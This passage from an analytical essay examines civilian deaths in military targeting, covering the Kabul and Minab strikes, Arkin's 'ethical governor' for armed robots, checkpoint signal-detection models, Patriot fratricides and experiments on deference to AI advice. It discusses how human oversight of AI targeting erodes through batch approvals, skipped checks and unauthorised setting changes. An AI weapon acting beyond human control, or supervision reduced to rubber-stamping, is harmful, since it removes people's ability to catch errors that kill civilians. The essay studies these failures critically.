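In Said's public account, nobody in the strike cell challenged the identification during those hours. He proposed appointing a "red team" member to point out that the activity on the screen "could also be very benign" (Military Times, 2021). *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* (Kaufman and Liebermann) reports that the video showed signs of children at the site two minutes before launch, but Said concluded that the people involved could not have been expected to notice them in real time. CNN had earlier reported that the CIA sent a warning about civilians,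 possibly including children, only seconds before the missile hit.

Fear for comrades is harder to dismiss here than in Uruzgan. Everyone in the strike cell knew what had happened at the airport that week, and the military classed the strike as self-defence. Said called the strike "an honest mistake" (Stars and Stripes, 2021), but his account deserves some caution because the military had an interest in it. According to a New York Times analysis of a 66-page internal report, relayed by Common Dreams, officials knew the strike had probably killed civilians, including children, while publicly denying it.

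Said also advised against generalising about drone strikes from a "very unique" case. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues in reply that his own account raises profound questions about the methods behind the whole programme. Two strikes are a small sample, but the similarities between Kabul and Uruzgan support Just Security's argument. In both cases, eleven years apart and in very different settings, Americans watched civilians for hours and read innocent behaviour as hostile.

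### A school on a target list

The 2026 strike on a school in Iran comes closest to a clean test, because nobody who worked on the target had reason to feel threatened by the building. On 28 February, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The research group Airwars identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*). Iranian state media gave a higher figure of 168 children and 14 teachers.

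The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the school strike. The government has not publicly accepted this. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes a nearly complete full report that officials planned to withhold until after the elections. In late November the Pentagon had still not stated the causes, according to 72news.ru (2026), a Russian site relaying The Atlantic. Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials.

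Their accounts agree on the basic error, which was that the main targeting database still listed the school as a military facility. The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, as satellite images from 2013 show. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) recounts that one analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. The analyst had therefore raised the doubt almost seven years before the strike, which left ample time to act on it.

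According to CNN's sources, as relayed in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), the Pentagon's target-development platform also carried more general alerts that some records needed checking again, and commanders set them aside to move quickly. Analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed ones for later. That was a reasonable way to protect American forces, but it meant analysts gave the least scrutiny to the places least able to hurt anyone.

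The hurry came from the administration, which wanted an overwhelming assault that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site, though the Los Angeles Times notes it's unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake. United Nations investigators concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence" and found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

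No investigator or news organisation has shown that an AI system decided to attack the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes the same point. The school's wrong label was in the database long before the war. According to NDTV, the Pentagon states that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Officials do describe a role for Maven Smart System, Palantir's decision-support system. It combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff draw up and rank targets. The school's record went into Maven with the others and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists that used to take hours took minutes.

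Reporters' sources disagree about how much this mattered. In March, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and others who blamed the people who compile target lists, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make the error, since a simple internet search could have turned up the school. In September, officials involved in the internal inquiry said that some personnel had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale information. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

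These accounts are compatible. People failed to correct the record, and some of their colleagues then trusted software to catch a kind of mistake it apparently didn't check for. Palantir has since added such a check, which supports Albergotti's view that software could have helped. But if CNN's sources are right, the targeting platform already had alerts, and commanders in a hurry overrode them. Nobody has shown that the strike would have been avoided without Maven, or that Maven made it more likely.

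### Does distance make killing easy?

Some critics of drones worry more about indifference than about honest mistakes. Dave Grossman argued in *On Killing* that the human aversion to killing weakens as the victim gets further away. He had found nobody who refused to kill, and no psychiatric injury from killing, at what he called maximum range, where the killer can see the victim only with an instrument such as radar or a remote camera.

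Drone crews decide from a safe distance, and some of them still develop symptoms of post-traumatic stress. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 1,084 operators and found clinically significant symptoms in 4.3 per cent, compared with 10 to 18 per cent among troops returning from deployment. Operators' medical records showed a rate below 1 per cent. The survey rate may be higher partly because a questionnaire is not a diagnosis, but airmen also have reason to hide symptoms that could stop them from flying.

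A comparison with other pilots is more informative, because troops returning from deployment include many who had been under fire. Otto and Webber (2013), in *Mental Health Diagnoses and Counseling Among Pilots of Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. The drone pilots had more new mental health problems, about 25 a year per 1,000 pilots compared with 16. The difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for age, deployments, length of service and earlier problems. Drone pilots seem to have about as many mental health problems as pilots who fly over the war, despite being much safer.

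One likely reason is that a drone crew is far from its victims but sees them up close. The pilot of a fast jet drops a bomb and leaves, whereas a drone crew may watch a man for days, see him with his children, and keep the camera on the site after the strike to count the bodies. But killing probably doesn't explain all of the distress. In Air Force surveys from around 2011, crews complained most about long hours, changing shifts and too few staff.

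The figures show that people who kill from a distance can suffer for it, but a person can fire readily and suffer later, so the figures aren't evidence that killing this way is difficult. The Uruzgan crew did not sound reluctant, and the pilot's complaint about the analysts suggests that he wanted them to find rifles. A better measure would be how often drone crews decline to fire when they could, compared with soldiers on the ground, but there are no good public figures for that.

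### Hurry without danger

Safety should still prevent some mistakes. The officer at a ship's gun has only seconds to decide because he may die if he waits. A drone crew that waits usually risks losing the target, or at worst a comrade, but never its own life. Police officers made some extra mistakes when a cannon was shooting at them. Removing the need to rush in self-defence should prevent mistakes like these, but not the larger number that the police would have made anyway.

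Commanders can also impose time pressure on people who are at a safe distance. The United States chose the day the war began, and no incoming missile forced anyone to approve the school at Minab as a target that morning. There may have been good military reasons for speed, since a surprise attack loses its value if the enemy has time to prepare. But the deadline came from a plan, and staff who felt no fear would still have faced it, along with the same wrong entry in the database.

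Distance can also make poor information harder to correct. In Kabul the strike cell had no source on the ground, so it could see a bag change hands but not what was inside. A frightened guard at a checkpoint can at least shout at a driver and watch how he responds. Ahmadi did not know that anyone suspected him, so he could do nothing to show they were wrong.

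## Would a weapon without fear kill fewer of the wrong people?

Unlike the strike cell in Kabul, a robot at a checkpoint could question a driver at close range, and it could do so without putting a soldier in danger. If the car blew up with nobody else nearby, the army would lose only the robot. This is the most attractive part of the case for armed robots made by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. He is convinced that they could behave better in war than soldiers and so kill fewer civilians, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly.

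### Six reasons to expect better of a robot

Arkin gives six reasons:

1. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when the identity of a target is uncertain.
2. Robots will eventually carry better battlefield sensors than human eyes and ears, including radar that penetrates walls.
3. Designers can leave out the emotions that cloud soldiers' judgement, such as fear and anger.
4. Robots need not be prone to scenario fulfilment, which he thinks contributed to the shooting down of Flight 655.
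5. A robot can combine more information from more sources before firing, and do it faster than a person.
6. A robot working alongside soldiers could monitor everyone's conduct and report abuses, and its presence might deter some of them.

Being expendable is different from being unemotional. Even a perfectly calm guard has good reason to fire early at a car that may explode, because he will die if he waits too long. An unemotional robot might also fire early if it was expensive and programmed to protect itself. A nervous soldier steering a cheap robot from a bunker can wait, because only the robot is at risk.

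A remote-controlled robot is just as expendable as an autonomous one, so expendability alone is not an argument for taking the person out of the decision. *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) notes that an autonomous weapon, unlike a remote-controlled one, can keep working when the enemy jams its radio link and can decide faster than a person. These are military advantages, and neither obviously protects civilians.

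Removing emotion should prevent a different kind of wrong, such as the mistreatment that angry troops in Iraq admitted to. Arkin lists many motives for killing civilians, including revenge, looting, punishing a population and wiping out future fighters, and calls such thinking alien to artificial intelligence. A robot would not take revenge for a dead friend, but punishing a population is often a policy, and a government that adopted it could program its robots to carry it out. Soldiers sometimes refuse such orders, and *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, also by Arkin, acknowledges the concern that armed forces may not want robots that can refuse.

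The monitoring proposal would address a real gap in reporting. In the Iraq survey, 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. But a robot could do the monitoring with a camera and no weapon.

### A checkpoint with a thousand people

Signal detection theory can show how much a robot might gain by waiting and how much it would need to gain by seeing better. Suppose that 980 civilians and 20 attackers reach a checkpoint over several months. A guard, human or robot, gives each person a score for how threatening they look. The scores of each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for civilians and 2 for attackers. The distance between the means is the guard's sensitivity, which is 2 in this case. The threshold is the score above which the guard fires.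 These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values.

| Who guards the checkpoint | Sensitivity | Fires above | Civilians shot (of 980) | Attackers missed (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened guard | 2 | 0.5 | 302 | 1 |
| The same guard, calmer | 2 | 0.75 | 222 | 2 |
| Expendable machine, free to wait | 2 | 2.5 | 6 | 14 |
| Machine that must stop 84% of attackers | 2 | 1 | 155 | 3 |
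| Machine with poorer sensors, free to wait | 1 | 2.5 | 6 | 19 |
| Machine with poorer sensors that must stop 84% of attackers | 1 | 0 | 490 | 3 |

The expendable machine shoots 6 civilians, while the frightened guard shoots 302. The machine is no better at telling who is dangerous, but it requires more evidence before it shoots. Little of this improvement needs to come from the absence of fear. In the police experiment with the pellet cannon, fear lowered the officers' threshold by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If calming the guard raised his threshold by the same amount, from 0.5 to 0.75, he would still shoot 222 civilians. Fear of real bullets may have a larger effect than fear of pellets, but most of the remaining gap comes from how much the guard has to lose by waiting.

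A formula makes this clearer. To keep the total harm as low as possible, a guard should fire at anyone whose score is above

*x* = *d*/2 + ln(49*r*)/*d*

where *d* is sensitivity, 49 is the number of civilians for each attacker, and *r* is the harm of shooting a civilian divided by the harm of missing an attacker. With a sensitivity of 2, a threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if missing an attacker is about 133 times as bad as shooting a civilian. A threshold of 2.5 makes sense if it is about 2.4 times as bad. A calm guard who put a very high value on his own life could therefore choose the same threshold as a frightened one. Replacing him with a machine that nobody minds losing takes his life out of the calculation.

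Waiting may still put other people's lives at risk. The waiting machine lets 14 attackers past. That may matter little if they can only wreck the machine, but a great deal if there is a crowded market behind it. Compared with the frightened guard, the machine shoots about 296 fewer civilians and lets 12 or 13 more attackers through. If everyone shot dies, and each attacker who gets through kills more than about 24 people, waiting causes more deaths than it prevents.

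A machine that has to protect the market must fire on less evidence than one that is free to wait. If it must stop 84 per cent of the attackers, it shoots 155 civilians. If it must stop as many as the guard does, it has to use his threshold and shoots 302 civilians, as he does, so it loses its advantage. The problem is worse with poorer sensors. A machine with a sensitivity of 1 shoots half of all the civilians to stop 84 per cent of the attackers. If it is free to wait, it shoots only six civilians but stops only one attacker. Commanders would have little use for such a machine and might well be tempted to lower its threshold.

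Waiting can also improve sensitivity if the machine uses the time to collect more evidence. Under the example's assumptions, four independent looks of equal quality would raise sensitivity from 2 to 4. The machine could then stop all but one of the attackers while shooting only about six civilians. This may be the best argument for a machine that can approach a suspicious car and look again from another angle. But the looks have to be independent, unlike those of the strike cell in Kabul.

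### How the ethical governor works

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe a prototype "ethical governor" meant to build restraint into an armed robot. They named it after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the robot's control software and its weapons, and it allows, changes or blocks any attack the software proposes.

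The governor first converts information from sensors, maps and mission orders into statements that are true or false, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It then works through a fixed series of checks:

1. Someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there is a military need for the attack.
2. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
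3. No prohibition applies. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, and a single one is enough to block the attack.
4. At least one obligation to fire applies. Obligations come from the rules of engagement, so the governor also blocks attacks that would be lawful but that the rules do not require.
5. Some combination of weapon, aim and release position would probably destroy the target without causing more harm to civilians than its military importance justifies. The governor searches for the combination that does the least harm.

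In logical notation, the robot may fire only if

*A* ∧ *D* ∧ ¬(*F*₁ ∨ *F*₂ ∨ …) ∧ (*O*₁ ∨ *O*₂ ∨ …) ∧ *P*

where *A* stands for the conditions in the first check, *D* for identification of the target, each *F* for a prohibition, each *O* for an obligation and *P* for proportionality. If any part fails, the robot does not fire. When the robot is too uncertain about a target, it can also manoeuvre to get more information, which would put the benefit of a second look into practice.

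Arkin and colleagues tested the governor in a simulation loosely based on a real event. A drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The control software proposed an attack because the researchers had set it to do so for every enemy it identified. The governor blocked the attack because the soldiers were near a cemetery, which it treated as protected cultural property, and gave the commander the reason.

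The simulation shows that the logic works when the inputs are right. But the rule that spared the mourners applies to the place, not the funeral, so it would not have protected the same men in an open field. It also depends on an accurate map. At Minab, a governor that relied on the American targeting database would have had no record of a school to protect.

Another component, the ethical adaptor, responds to mistakes. The robot estimates the harm to civilians before it fires and compares this with the harm that it and nearby troops observe afterwards. Casualties or unexpected damage increase a number called "guilt". As the number rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum it can only do jobs such as reconnaissance until people have reviewed what happened, unless an operator takes responsibility for overriding the lock. The amount added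 after an attack is

guilt = *a*(*β* − *θ*)

where *β* is a weighted total of casualties and damage, *θ* is a minimum set for the robot before the mission, and *a* is a factor between 0 and 1 that is smaller for more important missions. The same civilian deaths can therefore add less "guilt" on an important mission than on a routine one. The designers chose the weights arbitrarily, as placeholders.

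The roboticist Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, compares this "guilt" mechanism to a thermostat. He would prefer a neutral name such as "weapons disabler", because "guilt" suggests that the machine knows it has done wrong. Arkin and colleagues themselves state that the robot feels nothing. The name is misleading, but automatically restricting the robot's weapons after an unexpected death could still be useful. However, this can prevent only later mistakes, and only if somebody finds and reports the dead.

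Arkin and colleagues also say that the governor assumes accurate target identification, which they considered beyond the state of the art in most situations. The second of the five checks depends on it, and the later checks are of little value if the identification is wrong. Arkin lists other unsolved problems, including how to translate the laws of war into a form a machine can use, how to guarantee that the robot stays within its limits, and how to make clear who is responsible for it. He describes the prototype elsewhere as "baby-steps", and he supports a moratorium on deployment until such weapons meet international standards.

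### Where would such a robot fight?

Arkin (2015) limits his proposal to specialised missions in high-intensity wars between states, with robots working alongside soldiers and people able to override them. His examples include countering snipers, guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone and clearing rooms. He excludes counterinsurgency to reduce the chance of meeting civilians. This is sensible, but it weakens his comparison with soldiers. Some of his best evidence of how badly soldiers can behave is a survey from Iraq, where they were fighting the kind of counterinsurgency his robots would be kept out of. Clearing rooms is also an odd choice if the aim is to avoid civilians, because they may be inside.

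Sharkey doubts that machines will match soldiers at telling civilians from fighters, and gives three reasons. Their sensors are inadequate. A programmer could not turn the legal definition of a civilian into code, because an additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. And machines lack the common sense to understand what is happening around them. His example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that loiters until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database and dives on the radar if it is not friendly. The Harpy cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school.

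Sharkey wrote in 2012 that sensors might show that something was human but could not tell us much else. That claim has dated, because image recognition has improved a great deal since then. But better cameras do not resolve his other two objections. A clear picture of a man carrying a rifle does not show whether he is an insurgent, a policeman or a farmer guarding his sheep.

He also divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that will do the least harm, for which the US military already had software. The hard problem is deciding whether the target is worth the expected civilian deaths at all. The governor's last check solves the easy problem by searching the available options. It leaves the hard one to people, who have to specify how important each target is and how much harm that importance justifies.

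Arkin replies that he sees no fundamental scientific barrier to robots that behave more morally than people, though they will come "not soon and not easily". He points out that supersonic aircraft and space stations were also called impossible, but this shows only that sceptics are sometimes wrong. His better argument is that a robot does not need a person's full moral abilities, because it only has to do better than soldiers in a narrow set of situations.

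Sparrow, who is much more critical of these weapons, accepts that existing systems can tell a tank from civilian cars and trucks, and that an anti-submarine weapon is very unlikely to encounter a civilian vessel it could mistake for its target. But people seldom make these mistakes either, so machines would save few civilians in these situations. Machines could save the most civilians where people make many mistakes, such as in crowded towns, but those places are also difficult for machines.

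Flight 655 may be an exception. A machine that read the aircraft's altitude directly from the ship's computers would probably not have mistaken its climb for a descent. It might still have fired if its rules had treated any unidentified aircraft on that course as hostile.

### Surrender, wounds and toy guns

Even a machine that could identify every enemy soldier would still have to detect when it must stop attacking one. The law protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The governor has a step for this, in which the robot holds fire and sends friendly troops a request to take the soldier prisoner. But a person or a machine first has to recognise the surrender or the severity of the wounds, and Arkin lists this among the "profound technological challenges" that remain.

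Sparrow explains why surrender is particularly difficult for a machine to recognise. He suggests that a machine might identify enemy soldiers by looking for a human-sized source of heat within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. A soldier who has just dropped his rifle at his feet and raised his hands would still fit that description. To spare him, the machine must recognise that he is surrendering, but the signals vary between countries and kinds of unit. It may also have to judge whether he is sincere, because soldiers sometimes pretend to surrender to gain an advantage.

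Expendability helps here, as it does at the checkpoint. A soldier who believes a false surrender may die, whereas a robot can accept a doubtful one at the risk of being destroyed. But Sparrow points out that enemy troops could exploit a robot that accepted every surrender by putting up their hands when it arrived and resuming fighting when it left, potentially endangering other people. He also notes that such robots will probably be unable to take prisoners. Soldiers who surrendered to one with no human unit nearby might be entitled to fight again after a reasonable time, which would make even honest surrenders look suspicious.

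Surrender is easier to recognise in some kinds of combat. According to Sparrow, a tank crew typically turns the turret to the rear, opens the hatches and climbs out on top of the vehicle or stands beside it. A submarine can surface and fly a white flag. Aircraft have no widely accepted way to surrender in air combat, so the problem of recognising surrender hardly arises there. Sparrow considers confining autonomous weapons to such settings the most promising solution, although it would greatly restrict their use. Soldiers could also carry radio beacons that signal surrender. This might work for ships and tanks, but insurgents are unlikely to have beacons, and a soldier who had lost his would be in serious danger if the machine ignored his raised hands.

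Human Rights Watch argues that recognising a person's intentions requires understanding their emotions. It imagines a frightened mother who runs towards her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognise her fear and see that nobody means any harm. This is a good objection to a machine that fires at anyone who appears to hold a gun. But a frightened soldier might also shoot the children, and an expendable machine would not need to understand the mother if it could wait to see whether anyone fired. In *Ethics and Autonomous Systems*, Arkin writes that robots could take more risk for noncombatants than any soldier "in their right mind would". His argument is strong in this case if the machine has nobody else to protect.

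People also disagree about how well a machine must perform. Sparrow distinguishes three standards for recognising surrender: what soldiers actually achieve, what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, and something close to perfection. Arkin compares machines with actual soldiers. That is the right comparison for deciding whether a machine would kill fewer of the wrong people, but it is a low standard because it includes soldiers who did not bother to check. An army that could get its soldiers to take more care might save some of the same lives without the machine. Sharkey would rather spend the money on better ethical training, closer monitoring and holding soldiers accountable.

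### The missing comparison

As of 2026, no armed force appears to have published a field trial that compares how well autonomous weapons and soldiers tell fighters from civilians. The soldiers' error rate is nearly as uncertain as the machine's, because neither the Iraq survey nor the police experiment shows how often soldiers in combat shoot the wrong people.

A single accuracy figure would not settle the question. At the imaginary checkpoint, a machine that never fired would be right about 980 of 1,000 people, or 98 per cent. The expendable machine that stops six attackers and shoots six civilians would get the same score. A useful trial would need to report separately how many civilians and how many fighters each side shot, ideally at several thresholds, so that readers could tell better sensitivity from greater caution. It would also need to include people who are surrendering, wounded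 or trying to deceive the machine, because a test on clear pictures of tanks would leave out the hardest cases.

An army could run part of this trial by installing the software at a real checkpoint with no weapon attached, recording when it would have fired, and comparing its choices with those of the guards. Guards search many of the cars, so for a large share of the people who passed, the army would later know whether they had been carrying a bomb. It would soon learn how many civilians the software would have shot. Attackers are rare, so it might take years to learn how many of them the software would have missed.

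## Does a person on the loop still make the decision?

An army that did not trust its checkpoint software to fire alone could still arm it and post a guard who can stop it from firing. Armed forces usually count this as human control, but the guard contributes to the decision only if he can recognize the software's mistakes well enough to stop it more often when it is wrong than when it is right. A guard who blocked one attack in ten at random would spare some civilians, but only by chance.

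Supervisors can lose this ability because they have too little time or too many alerts. They can also lose track of the situation after hours of watching a machine work correctly, or get used to accepting whatever it recommends.

### How a reviewer falls behind

Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, illustrate the process with a scene from the television comedy *I Love Lucy*. Lucy and her friend Ethel have to wrap chocolates as they pass on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they start eating the chocolates and stuffing them into their clothes. Their supervisor comes back, sees that no unwrapped chocolates have got through, and calls for a faster belt.

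Hill and Gerras expect something similar to happen to officers who approve targets proposed by AI. Sensors and unmanned weapons will require more decisions than people can make, and a backlog will form. The officers can't slow the war, so they will improvise. They may approve targets in batches, which in effect moves them from in the loop to on the loop. They may accept recommendations without making the required checks. Or they may change the system's settings without permission, so that it shows them less information or handles more cases by itself.

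The pressure starts before the reviewer is fully occupied. If alerts arrive at random and review times also vary at random, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time an alert waits before a reviewer starts on it:

wait = *s* × *u*/(1 − *u*)

where *s* is the average time a review takes and *u* is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. Suppose a review takes ten minutes. An alert waits ten minutes on average if the reviewer is busy half the time, but 90 minutes if he is busy 90 per cent of the time. A truck carrying a missile launcher may be long gone by then. The reviewer therefore has a reason to skimp on checks even though he has a tenth of his shift free.

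The operator's commander may not notice careless approvals, because they look the same in the records as careful ones. The commander sees an empty queue and may conclude that it could move faster.

Hill and Gerras argue that lethal AI systems that decide without human intervention are probably inevitable, because people will slow down any system that has to wait for them. They offer no measurements, and their conclusion is broader than their argument supports. An army can also add reviewers or make fewer attacks per hour. The attacker largely sets the pace in an air offensive, although the enemy sets it when an army is defending itself against missiles.

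Too little work can also harm supervision. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Operators of air defence systems have a similar job. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) relays a general's description of the work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

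### One minute to identify a Tornado

Patriot is an American air defence system whose computer tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles. It can fire by itself or wait for an operator. Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members.

According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight towards them. Their equipment sent an electronic IFF (identification friend or foe) query, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they launched.

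The missing IFF response was weaker evidence than it seemed. The computer's classification already depended partly on it, so the battery crew counted the same evidence twice when they noted it. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that the aircrew did not know about. All the coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on the way from the United States. It could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was isolated, not that the weapon fired by itself. The published summary does not name the firing mode, but it states that the crew launched the missile, which would put them in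 the loop.

Hesitation would probably have saved the Tornado, because the inquiry found that if the crew had delayed, the aircraft's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew also believed a missile was coming for them, so fear may have hurried them. The American investigators concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

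Automation bias means accepting a machine's output when other evidence should have led someone to reject it. The term would be a little unfair to this crew, who had almost no other evidence. Knowing when to doubt the computer might have helped them. Its criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many kinds from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The crew's training also concentrated on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on recognising false alarms. If an enemy has few weapons of a certain kind, most alarms about that kind of weapon will be false, even with a good radar.

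Ten days later a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. More people were involved in identifying this aircraft, but operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook it for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but that the military's summary gave no more detail.

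The published official findings do not make clear which firing mode the system was in or how much time was available. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, gives a fuller account in *Army of None* (2018). He says the system was in automatic firing mode, but its launchers were on standby, so it could not yet fire. When a false missile track appeared, the crew received an order to bring the launchers to ready. They did so, and the system fired by itself. If Scharre is right, nobody realised that bringing the launchers to ready would make the system fire.

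The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. According to SpaceNews, it found that the systems had too much autonomy and that their operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets. It also blamed poor identification systems and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. The panel called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*). Giving the crews a greater role would not have helped much without better identification. The crew that fired on the Tornado had the power to decide, but their screen showed a missile. Ding (2024) argues that decisions by procurement officials and contractors during software development were central to these accidents, though operators made mistakes too.

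Fox News reports that Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion, so two of the 11 targets they destroyed were friendly aircraft. Relying on the computer and firing quickly makes sense under a heavy missile attack, when a crew might face several missiles at once. But nine missiles over the whole invasion was not a heavy attack, and the army could have required crews to check more before firing.

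### Advice from a robot that is guessing

Accident reports describe cases where supervision failed, while experiments can measure how often people give way to a machine that is wrong. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case in which a robot gave random advice.

Participants in the simulated drone missions saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each marked the place as containing enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had unlimited time to say which symbol it had carried. The robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. Each participant did this 12 times. The experimenters had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike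 so that they would take the task seriously. They had also programmed the robot to describe itself as fallible.

When the robot disagreed, the 135 students in the first experiment reversed their answers 58.3 per cent of the time, and the 423 American adults in the second, online experiment did so 67.3 per cent of the time. Accuracy in those rounds fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent among the students and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent among the online group. The robot disagreed in half the rounds, so accuracy across all rounds fell about half as much. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants reversed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent of those with a plain machine that displayed its verdict as text.

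The participants' choices were reasonable given what they believed. If two observers make independent mistakes and enemies are as common as civilians, the best choice when the observers disagree is to side with the more accurate one. The online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. They were wrong about the robot, but they couldn't find out because nobody told them which answers were correct. Supervisors in war may often be in the same position, because it can take months to learn who was in a building, if anyone finds out at all.

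Some of this deference may have nothing to do with machines. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) compared advice from an AI with advice from a human analyst. In the study, 9,000 adults in nine countries had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, about half of it wrong, from an adviser described as either well tested or still in testing. Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, and did so most often when the adviser was a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still in testing, they were more willing to follow the AI than the human.

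Knowing a little about AI seems to have made people slightly more compliant. Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after its advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, because half the advice was right.

Soldiers may behave differently from the public. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, conducted in 2022. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Among only the trials in which the AI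 was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

The cadets' training may explain this, but the study can't show that it does. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in the practice rounds against 52 per cent for the public, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. They had also had three more years to get used to AI, and they were more sceptical of it. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, whereas the public clearly tended to agree.

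Cadets were also recorded as rejecting correct advice from the AI in 44.4 per cent of trials, and the public in 45.1 per cent, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. These percentages are shares of 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, which is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. They therefore probably overstate distrust of the AI, because they seem to include many cases in which a participant was already right, received matching advice and kept the same answer. Still, excessive distrust can be as dangerous as excessive trust. The crew of Vincennes fired although their own combat system had recorded that the airliner was climbing.

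People in the aircraft studies deferred to the advice much less often than people in the drone simulation, even after allowing for differences in how the researchers counted this. The most likely reason is that a cadet could look at the wing again, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol they had seen briefly. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were in a situation closer to that of Holbrook's participants. Their position may even have been worse, because everyone in these experiments gave their own answer before hearing the advice, while a Patriot operator sees the computer's label first.

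### Twenty seconds for each name

The best-known allegation of nominal human supervision concerns Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on it for the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and had at one point marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. They also said the army adopted it after checking a sample and finding it about 90 per cent accurate.

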